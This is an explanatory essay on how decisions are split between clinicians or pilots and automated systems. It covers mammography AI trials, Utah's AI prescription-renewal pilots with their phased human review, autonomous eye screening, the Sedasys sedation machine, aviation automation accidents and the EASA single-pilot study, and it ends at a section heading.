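Breast screening has the longest record of doctors sharing a decision with software. Radiologists look at *mammograms*, X-rays of the breast, from women without symptoms and decide whom to call back for more tests. In the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, while most European programmes use two. American clinics added software alongside their single radiologist. Two decades later, some European programmes began replacing the second radiologist with software.

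### Computer-aided detection

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first *computer-aided detection* (CAD) system for mammograms in 1998. The radiologist first read the mammogram on her own, then displayed the software's marks on suspicious spots and looked again. She made the final decision about whether to call the woman back.

Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payments for computer-aided detection (CAD) in 2002. By 2008 radiologists were using CAD on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population, according to Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*.

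Computer-aided detection (CAD) performed poorly in everyday practice. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) covered 43 American centres, seven of which introduced CAD. At those seven, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth, while the number of cancers found hardly changed. Lehman and colleagues later compared about 496,000 mammograms read with CAD and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way, and cleared about the same share of healthy women.

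False marks probably explain much of this. Suppose CAD puts two false marks on every mammogram, and five women in 1,000 have cancer. A radiologist then sees 2,000 false marks for every five cancers. If she follows up many of them, healthy women have needless biopsies. If she gets used to dismissing them, she may also dismiss marks that point to real cancers.

CAD nevertheless stayed in use for years. Clinics received a payment for each mammogram they ran through it, radiologists lost no authority or income to it, and patients could not tell whether it had helped them. This division of decisions between radiologists and software was stable but did little for patients.

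British researchers tested similar software as a replacement for the second reader. *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) compared one reader using CAD with the usual two readers. The single reader found 198 of 227 cancers and the pair found 199, although the single reader called back slightly more women (3.9% compared with 3.4%). CAD had looked worthless as an extra check on one radiologist. It looked fairly good as a substitute for a second, but Britain continued to use two readers.

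### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a newer AI in a role closer to the British one. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. It also marked suspicious areas, as CAD had done. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI.

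The researchers then waited two years to count *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. These include cancers that the radiologists missed and cancers that grew after the screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

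| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 centimetres or more advanced | 38 | 48 |

The trial's main purpose was to check that the AI-supported arrangement did not lead to many more interval cancers than standard reading. The researchers decided in advance to call it *non-inferior* if the data ruled out a rate more than 20% higher. The ratio of the AI-supported rate to the standard rate was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the arrangement narrowly met the criterion.

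Passing that test does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. The range includes 1, which would mean no difference. The results are compatible with a fall of 35%, or about six fewer interval cancers per 10,000 women, and with a rise of 18%, or about three more. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases" in *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The count was lower with AI, at 82 compared with 93, but a difference of 11 among so many women could easily be chance.

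The difference in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031), but it is also harder to interpret. The percentages imply that screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, yet only 11 fewer cancers appeared in the AI group over the next two years. Many of the extra cancers would probably have stayed unnoticed for longer than that. Finding them earlier may have prevented a dangerous cancer in some women, while others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. Two years is too short to tell how common each outcome was.

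The saving in labour is much clearer. Lund University reports that the arrangement cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, to a little over one reading per mammogram instead of two. Breast radiologists are in short supply, so a programme could reasonably adopt the arrangement for the labour saving alone, as long as it was no worse for patients.

MASAI tested the risk score and the marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Its AI was also far more accurate than the 1998 CAD. Still, the pattern matches other evidence that dividing cases tends to work better than asking a person to redo a decision the machine has already made.

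### The last human reader

According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have started to introduce AI-supported screening, as have other parts of Europe. Several programmes did so before MASAI's final results.

In the Danish capital region, only one radiologist has read each mammogram that AI scores as low-risk since late 2021. Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues (2024), in *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer*, found that reading work fell by about a third and the share of screened women found to have cancer rose from 0.70% to 0.82%. They compared different years, so other changes may have contributed.

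*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes software used in Germany that labelled some mammograms as normal and warned radiologists who were about to clear a suspicious one. Two radiologists still read every mammogram. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, but they chose when to use it, so the comparison was not randomised.

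In 2023, the Capio Sankt Göran hospital in Stockholm began using AI in place of one of the two radiologists who read each screening mammogram. The hospital had taken part in a study by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, in which readings by one radiologist and the AI led to the detection of 261 cancers, compared with 250 for readings by two radiologists.

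All of these arrangements keep at least one human reader. In the Stockholm study, the AI's flags alone would have led to 246 detected cancers, almost as many as two radiologists found. But radiologists discussed every flagged mammogram before calling a woman back, so the study did not test letting software make the whole decision. In the United States, federal law requires a qualified physician to interpret each mammogram.

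The pressure to remove the last radiologist will probably be greatest for the mammograms with the lowest risk scores. Suppose 50,000 of these mammograms contain ten visible cancers, and a radiologist who reads them all finds five, or one for every 10,000 mammograms she reads. A programme short of radiologists might save more lives by having her give the riskiest mammograms a second look. She would also find it hard to stay alert while reading thousands of normal images, and her results could then be used to argue for dropping her.

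### Prescription renewals in Utah

In October 2025 Utah agreed to let Doctronic, a health company, use AI to decide whether to renew prescriptions, a decision the law reserves for licensed clinicians. The signed text, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), describes how the arrangement works.

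The patient proves her identity and photographs her old prescription label or pill bottle. The system looks for a more recent prescription in a national database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in her health. If everything fits the guidelines, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change the treatment. It must pass the case to a doctor if the information conflicts or the case is too complex, and the patient or pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

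The agreement bars controlled substances, such as opioids. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* lists injections and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder drugs as further exclusions. That left about 190 drugs, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban.

Human review was to shrink in three phases. For the first 250 patients, doctors would check every renewal before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they would check every renewal after it had reached the pharmacy. From then on, they would check only 5–10% of renewals each month.

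The public heard mostly about the last phase. In January 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* called the system "autonomous AI", and Becker's Hospital Review described it as renewing prescriptions "without physician involvement", although its article also mentioned the initial review. At that stage a doctor approved every renewal. On Liu and Liu's scale, the service was at A2 (human-confirmed execution) and had permission to move to A3 (bounded delegated action) later.

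### The licensing board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, learned of the service only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April, the board asked the state to suspend the service immediately. It argued that each refill requires a new clinical decision, because a patient may have developed side effects, started another drug or stopped benefiting from the current one.

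The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so patients were already getting the normal standard of care, and that the board's role was advisory. The doctors' reviews were a good defence of the first phase, but the board's concern applied mainly to the later phases, in which a patient could receive the drug before a doctor had looked at her answers.

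The objection still had some effect. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that the state removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, from the drug list. The state also raised the requirement for leaving the first phase from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 for each group of medications, and it still has to approve the move. The list has at least nine groups, so if the requirement refers to these groups, doctors would check at least 2,250 renewals in advance.

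The change matters because 250 mostly easy cases provide little evidence about a rare danger. If the AI made a serious mistake in 1.2% of renewals, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 250. A clean record on blood-pressure pills would also be weak evidence that the AI can safely renew blood thinners. Scripps News quotes the board's chair, Alan Smith, warning that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

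### What the first months showed

Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state also had no robust evidence that patients benefited, because most measurements of benefit were due in later phases.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the five months of results that followed in percentages, which are given below as counts per 1,000 requests.

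| AI's decision | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65, because the doctor wanted more information first |
| Pass to a doctor (280) | 193 | 87, because the doctor thought the AI was too cautious |

If the second phase had already begun, those 65 renewals would have gone to the pharmacy before a doctor asked for, say, a blood test. Most might have done no harm. In its own analyses, Doctronic had rated earlier disagreements between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation for the licensing board, reported that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they did with each other.

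Agreement between doctors and the AI is an imperfect test because the doctors judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so they might not notice a question it had failed to ask. In a stronger test, some doctors would interview a sample of the patients themselves, without seeing the AI's recommendation.

Another of Utah's agreements lets Legion Health's AI renew psychiatric prescriptions. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that doctors must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 cases before it can advance. If two doctors agree only about 91% of the time, a competent doctor could fail that test too. An AI could pass only if its cases were easier or if the company counted fewer differences of opinion as disagreements. A regulator would learn more from how serious the disagreements were than from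 how often they occurred.

Legion's agreement is meant to limit the AI to easier cases. It excludes antipsychotics and benzodiazepines, and the AI must hand over any patient who shows signs of suicidality, mania or pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*.

### First prescriptions, and where review stands now

Scripps News reported in July 2026 that doctors were still reviewing every Doctronic order, though the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Origo's Hungarian news article *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reports that in October doctors still had to approve every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. Doctronic's agreement was due to end that month unless the state extended it. The "autonomous" service therefore seems to have operated with a doctor's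 approval each time during its first year.

Another company, Nolla Health, took the step to first prescriptions, also in October. Its app analyses photographs of a patient's face and chooses an acne treatment. It can prescribe only eight creams and gels, to adults with mild to moderate acne. It stops or hands over to a clinician if, for example, the acne is severe or the patient is pregnant.

According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), doctors will review all of the AI's prescriptions in advance only for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, they will review prescriptions weekly, after the AI has issued them, and later they will check at least 10% each month. Before the advance review can end, the AI must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and must never have missed a case it should have stopped. Under the agreement,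 doctors would go back to reviewing every prescription in advance after a severe adverse event.

Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved its service, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla's chief medical adviser already hopes to lower the minimum age to 13, and the company is considering birth control. The law professor Michelle Mello had warned of such "scope creep", in which a system people have accepted for one task is used for others with less scrutiny.

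Companies also have a financial incentive to reduce review. Doctronic initially charged $4 per renewal. If a doctor's time costs the company $120 an hour, that fee would cover only two minutes of review. The company can keep that price only if it loses money, hurries its doctors or stops having them check every renewal.

Prescriptions will carry a clinician's name even after the advance review ends. Utah's AI office presents this as a safeguard because it keeps a practitioner accountable for every order. But the Doctronic agreement promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal for which she relied on the AI and did not deal with the patient, though patients can still sue. In later phases, the named prescriber may never have seen the request, a situation Utah's draft law on meaningful review is meant to address.

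### Eye screening without a doctor

In 2018, the FDA cleared IDx-DR, an American AI system that makes a diagnostic decision without a doctor's approval. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. People with diabetes need regular checks for the condition, but many never see an eye specialist.

A staff member in an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes. Software analyzes the photographs, and the result is either to refer the patient to a specialist or to test her again in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to judge, the software gives no diagnosis. The clinic can act on the result without a person interpreting the photographs.

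In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested an AI system that diagnoses diabetic retinopathy on its own, using patients at ten primary-care sites. The system correctly identified 87.2% of patients who had more than mild retinopathy and 90.7% of those who did not. If 100 of every 1,000 patients had more than mild retinopathy, the system would refer 87 of them and 84 of the other 900. Specialists would examine 171 people instead of 1,000, but 13 people who needed a referral would not get one.

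Those 13 are a drawback, but many patients would otherwise have no examination. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which every young patient offered the AI test at a diabetes clinic completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist.

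The division has lasted, and the FDA has cleared competing systems, but adoption has been slow. The United States has more than 30 million people with diabetes, yet *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) counted only about 15,000 insurance claims for such tests between 2018 and mid-2023.

### The sedation machine

Sedasys, a machine made by Johnson & Johnson, was in use for only a short time. The FDA approved it in 2013 to sedate healthy adults with propofol during colonoscopies and similar examinations. Because too much propofol can stop a patient's breathing, anaesthesia specialists usually give it. Sedasys monitored the patient's oxygen, breathing and heart, and regularly prompted the patient to squeeze a handset. If the patient stopped responding or their oxygen fell, the machine reduced or stopped the drug.

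In a trial of 1,000 patients by Pambianco, Vargo and colleagues (2011), *Computer-assisted personalized sedation for upper endoscopy and colonoscopy*, patients sedated by a machine had smaller drops in oxygen and recovered faster than those who received the usual sedatives from a doctor and nurse. The trial did not compare the machine with propofol given by an anaesthetist, the service it threatened to replace. Anaesthetists' organisations opposed the machine, sales were weak, and its manufacturer withdrew it in 2016.

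The FDA still required hospitals using the machine to have an anaesthesia professional immediately available, because a patient who stops breathing needs help within minutes. It also allowed the machine to be used only for light to moderate sedation, but many doctors and patients had become used to deeper sedation.

Hospitals had little to gain financially either. Suppose an anaesthetist bills the insurer $600 for a colonoscopy, while the machine costs the hospital $150 per patient and brings in no separate payment. Switching to the machine saves $450 overall, but the insurer saves $600 and the hospital loses $150. American hospitals faced a similar choice, because insurers generally paid for an anaesthetist separately but included moderate sedation in the fee for the examination.

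Both machines did a narrow task well in trials, so accuracy alone does not explain why only one lasted. The eye test was designed for clinics that had no eye specialist, and it sent specialists new patients instead of taking over their work. From 2021 it also had its own billing code, so clinics could charge for it. Most importantly, the clinic needs no specialist standing by, because after a wrong result there is usually still time for someone to notice the disease before the patient loses her sight. These are only two products, and Johnson & Johnson might have kept Sedasys going if it had sold better at first, but Sedasys would still have needed a specialist on standby.

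Prescription renewals differ in how much harm a mistake can do before someone catches it. An unsuitable allergy tablet or acne cream will rarely do serious harm before the patient can report a problem, but a blood thinner can cause a dangerous bleed before a doctor checks a sample of renewals at the end of the month. Utah's revised agreement allows advance review to end separately for each group of medications, so the state could end it for allergy tablets and keep it for blood thinners.

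## Aviation

Airlines have divided work between people and machines for longer than hospitals have, and they removed crew members from the cockpit as machines took over their jobs. In the 1950s, an airliner might carry a captain, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator, according to the Bosnian Forbes article *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Of these roles, only the captain and co-pilot remain.

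| Crew member | Main work | What replaced it | When the job disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio operator | Sending and receiving Morse code | Voice radio that pilots could use themselves | 1950s and 1960s |
| Navigator | Fixing the position from stars and radio signals | Doppler radar and inertial navigation | 1960s and 1970s |
| Flight engineer | Watching the engines, fuel, electricity and cabin pressure | Computers that monitor these systems and display faults | From the 1980s |

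The last of these changes, removing the flight engineer, was the most disputed. In 1980 the US Federal Aviation Administration approved the DC-9 Super 80 jet for two pilots. The main pilots' union wanted a third crew member on new jets and threatened a strike. President Reagan appointed a three-person task force in March 1981, and the union agreed to accept its findings. In July the task force concluded that two pilots could fly the aircraft safely and that safety did not justify requiring a third crew member. It reached the same conclusion about three upcoming jets, the Boeing 757, Boeing 767 and Airbus A310. Boeing had already started building 767s with a flight engineer's station and had to convert about 30 of them.

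Through all of these changes, the human captain has kept command of the aircraft. The captain is responsible for the flight and has final authority over it, including the authority to break ordinary rules in an emergency. A captain today may fly by hand for only a few minutes of a long flight, but still decides whether to take off, turn back or land somewhere else.

Aviation has three ways to decide whether the pilot or the machine prevails when they move the controls in opposite directions, a conflict that final authority does not settle. Software can limit what the pilot can command, a rule can require the pilot to follow the machine's instructions, or the machine can take over when the pilot stops responding.

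### Limits on what the pilot can command

The *flight envelope* is the range of speeds, angles and forces within which an aircraft can fly safely. On many modern airliners, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the surfaces on the wings and tail. The software can therefore block a command that would take the aircraft outside the envelope.

In normal operation, the computers on the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, prevent the pilot from banking more than 67 degrees or pulling more than 2.5 times the force of gravity, however hard she moves the controls. They also prevent her from raising the nose so far that the aircraft stalls, which happens when air meets the wings at too steep an angle and they lose much of their lift. The Boeing 777, introduced in 1995, lets the pilot override its bank limit. If she banks more than 35 degrees, the control wheel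 pushes back as a warning, but she can bank further by turning it harder.

With the Airbus design, a pilot who sees a mountain ahead can immediately pull the stick all the way back, without having to judge how far is safe. In January 2009 an A320 lost power in both engines after hitting a flock of geese, and its captain landed it on the Hudson River in New York. American investigators found that the software's limits had let him pull fully back without risking a stall, but that the software had also weakened some of his commands to raise the nose just before the aircraft touched the water.

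Boeing's design allows for emergencies that nobody foresaw. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific. Its crew pulled out of the dive at about five times the force of gravity, twice the aircraft's design limit. The wings bent, but everyone on board survived. Airbus limits might have prevented that recovery, although they might also have prevented the steep roll that led to the dive. Accident rates have not shown which design is safer, because serious accidents are rare with both and the aircraft differ in many other ways.

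Under either design, the pilot decides where to go. The Airbus software has a narrow veto, much like the one Fitts and his colleagues suggested for air traffic control in 1951.

### Collision-avoidance orders

Airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) in case air traffic controllers fail to keep two aircraft apart. TCAS exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and estimates when each will be closest. If a collision still looks possible about 15 to 35 seconds before that point, it orders the crew to climb or descend. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one orders a climb and the other a descent.

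On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was working two screens alone while his colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled part of his warning system and disrupted the telephones. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the automated collision avoidance system on board both aircraft, ordered the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The controller could not see these orders and repeated his instruction. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the 757's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on board died.

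The German investigators reported in 2004 that the Tupolev's crew had acted against the TCAS order, but that the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's flight manual treated TCAS as an additional aid, less important than the controller's instructions. The planes would have been safe if both crews had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. Japanese investigators had already examined a similar case from January 2001, in which two Japan Airlines jets narrowly missed each other after one captain followed a controller instead of TCAS.

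In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body that sets aviation standards, clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS order even if a controller tells them to do something else, unless following the order would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports the order, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the pilot says the conflict is over.

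TCAS takes priority over the controller for reasons that would not apply to most of a controller's work. Its information is more recent than the controller's radar picture, and only TCAS coordinates directly with the other aircraft. Its authority covers a single climb or descent, usually for less than a minute, and the crew then goes back to following the controller.

### Landing without the pilot

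Airliners have been able to land automatically in fog for decades, but the crew still has to choose the runway, set up the approach and supervise the landing. An emergency landing system does all of this if the pilot can't. The best known is Garmin's Autoland, first certified in 2020 and now installed in more than 2,500 aircraft, according to *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026). All of these are private or business aircraft, not airliners.

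A passenger can start Autoland by pressing a button. It also starts automatically if the pilot stops using the controls for a certain time or the cabin loses pressure. The system then picks an airport, flies there, broadcasts radio announcements, lowers the wheels, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

Garmin's Emergency Autoland had its first real use on 20 December 2025. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) describes how two pilots were flying an otherwise empty aircraft out of Aspen, Colorado, when it lost cabin pressure at about 23,000 feet. They put on oxygen masks, and Autoland switched on automatically. The aircraft's operator says the pilots were well and could have taken back control. But they were in icy cloud over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed, so they left the system on and let it land the aircraft near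 Denver.

Autoland sent controllers a radio message that the pilot was incapacitated, which the operator says was wrong. The FAA said the pilot had lost communication with controllers, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). The operator also complained that the emergency functions were all-or-nothing, so the pilots could talk to controllers only as far as the system allowed.

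The system had taken control, but the pilots could still take it back, and in practice they delegated the landing. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that this was still the only recorded real-world activation in October 2026. One success is weak evidence of reliability, since a system that failed half the time would have had an even chance of succeeding. The tests Garmin had to complete for certification are a better reason for confidence.

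### Air France 447

All three methods require the crew to know what the machine is doing and what it has stopped doing. On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain was resting, with two co-pilots in charge. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected because the speed readings no longer agreed. The unreliable readings also switched off the software limit that normally prevents a stall. One co-pilot now had to fly by hand without knowing his speed, at 35,000 feet, where the aircraft is harder to control.

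According to the French investigators' final report, published in 2012, the crew could have held a suitable nose angle and engine power until the readings returned, which took about a minute. Instead, the pilot pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, slowed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and could not work out what was wrong. Less than three minutes later the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

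Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand or handling unreliable speed readings at high altitude. The stall warning also misled them, because the system treated very low speed readings as invalid. The warning stopped when the aircraft was most deeply stalled and came back when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to cause the problem.

The co-pilots were in the position Bainbridge had described, taking over in an emergency with little practice. The French investigators looked beyond the pilot's mistake and recommended more training in manual flying and changes to the aircraft's displays and warnings. Blaming only the pilot would have made him what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who is blamed for the failure of a system he had limited control over.

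### The 737 MAX

In two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, an automated system took too much control from the pilots. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. This made the MAX handle more like the older aircraft, so that airlines could avoid expensive retraining. Boeing did not describe MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

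MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. On that flight, the sensor's reading of the nose's angle to the airflow was about 21 degrees too high. According to the Indonesian investigators' 2019 report, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered this more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small.

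Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and switch off the motor that moved the stabiliser. But the crew also faced a false stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings. They were used to pulling back on the control column, which on older 737s stopped the automatic system from pushing the nose down, but MCAS could continue despite this. The pilots could in theory override the software, but to do so they had to identify a system that nobody had told them about while fighting its effects.

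The next crash showed that warning pilots about the fault was not enough. By the time Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off in March 2019, Boeing had told airlines about the fault and explained how to respond. The crew switched off the stabiliser motor, but the aircraft was going too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand. After the motor had power again, MCAS pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died. American and French investigators later complained that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's mistakes, including leaving the engines at high power.

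Regulators grounded the MAX, and the FAA let it fly again after 20 months. The revised MCAS compares readings from two sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and can't push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. Pilots must also train in a simulator to handle a failure.

### One pilot alone in cruise

Airlines might next remove one of the two pilots. On long flights, they carry three or four pilots so they can take turns sleeping. Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in 2017 to consider smaller crews, according to Forbes. Airbus also worked with the airline Cathay Pacific on a plan to have one pilot at the controls for most of a long flight by 2025.

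The manufacturers argue that a pilot has little to do in cruise and that cockpits are already highly automated. They say that with better warnings, new procedures and equipment to detect a sick pilot, one pilot could fly while the other slept. Supporters also expect this to save airlines money and ease a shortage of pilots.

EASA commissioned research on whether flying with one pilot at the controls would be as safe as flying with two. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) presents the results. It covers extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs), in which one pilot is alone during cruise, and single-pilot operations (SiPOs), in which one pilot flies the whole way. The researchers drew on earlier studies, interviews, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment used an Airbus A320 simulator to study sleep and fatigue,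 and the other an A350 simulator to study how a lone pilot handled emergencies.

In the tested arrangement, the resting pilot was away for 150 minutes, including time to wake up properly and be briefed. European rules already let a pilot nap during cruise, but for no more than 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover.

#### Noticing that a pilot is ill

In a 1971 simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation, ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes. Rutten and colleagues concluded that available sensors could not match a human colleague at detecting incapacitation, particularly if the pilot was confused or drowsy but still conscious. One alternative is for cabin crew to visit the cockpit every 15 minutes. If a pilot fell ill at a random moment, the crew would arrive seven and a half minutes later on average, and they might not recognise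 a subtle problem.

Complete incapacitation is rare, but the companion *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) shows why a second pilot matters when it happens. American accident data from 1980 to 1989 included 32 incapacitations on charter and similar commercial flights, which led to 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. There were also 51 incapacitations on scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot landed safely every time. An emergency landing system, which was not available then, might have saved some of the charter flights.

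Milder problems seem far more common. In the survey, pilots said they had noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, probably including cases of severe tiredness. At that rate, subtle incapacitation would affect the lone pilot in about one of every 200 segments of 150 minutes. The true rate could be lower if pilots who had seen a colleague in trouble were more likely to answer the survey, or higher if pilots missed some cases. Being alone might also make tiredness worse. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the segment, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

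#### Waking the other pilot

Earlier research found that people can be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking. The A320 experiment did not find that grogginess made crews worse at dealing with an engine fire, even though the resting pilot had been awake for less than three minutes. But few crews took part, and that pilot was already in the cockpit when the fire began. Crews also said it was hard to work together again after an interrupted rest.

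A rule that keeps a pilot who has just woken out of decisions for a fixed time may be unworkable in a real emergency. Pilots in the A350 experiment had trouble following such a rule, and some thought it unrealistic to expect a captain to stay uninvolved. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, both pilots would typically have only 15 to 30 seconds before they became unable to act. The sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time.

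#### Checking each other's work

Two pilots also catch each other's mistakes. In one simulated emergency, a pilot left alone chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the choice only after the other pilot returned. Rutten and colleagues think software could check some predictable tasks, but they found no technology or procedure that could replace a second pilot's checks in general.

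The researchers concluded that flying with one pilot in cruise could not currently be shown to be as safe as flying with two. This does not show that it is more dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some planned systems, so they could not estimate how well these would work. It is still reasonable to expect the manufacturers to prove that flying with one pilot is as safe, because flying with two is already very safe and passengers would bear the risk of a mistake.

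The economic case also looked weaker than supporters suggest. The researchers expected no savings unless regulators let pilots work longer hours, and found no sign that regulators would. Airlines would still have to pay for new equipment and training.

#### The pilots' unions

Pilots' unions oppose any reduction in the number of pilots in the cockpit. In Fliegerweb's *VC lehnt Single Pilot Operations ab*, the German union Vereinigung Cockpit rejects leaving one person alone in the cockpit in any phase of flight, arguing that no system could make up for the loss of the second pilot. Unions have an interest in protecting their members' jobs, just as manufacturers have an interest in selling aircraft that need fewer pilots. The European study supports the union's main safety argument, but the union's objection to a lone pilot in any phase of flight goes beyond the evidence.

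Some evidence can support either side. *ECA sieht kaum Fortschritte beim Ermüdungsmanagement der Airlines* reports that three in four pilots surveyed by the European Cockpit Association, a federation of unions, had briefly fallen asleep in the cockpit. This could be a reason to give pilots longer rests during the flight, or a reason never to leave one alone in the cockpit.

#### What has happened since

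EASA accepted the conclusion and now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors whether pilots are alert, and to prove its benefits on ordinary two-pilot flights before anyone considers a smaller crew. The navigator and flight engineer likewise left the cockpit after the equipment that replaced them had been shown to work. In *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, Dubois expects that Airbus's advanced automation project, Dragonfly, may remain at the research stage for some years.

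EASA is also writing rules for AI in aviation. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency published its first proposal in November 2025 and extended its guidance in June 2026 to advanced automation that might operate with no person present. For now, developers are offering tools that leave the decision to the crew. One, from the Spanish company Kairós, helps pilots compare options and spot uncertainty, and the company says "the pilot remains the decision-maker". Such a tool might have helped the pilot who chose the wrong airport, but that would have to be tested.

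*FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft* (Htin, 2026) reports that from 29 September 2026 the US FAA withdrew exemptions that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets certified for two.

### Why the division has lasted

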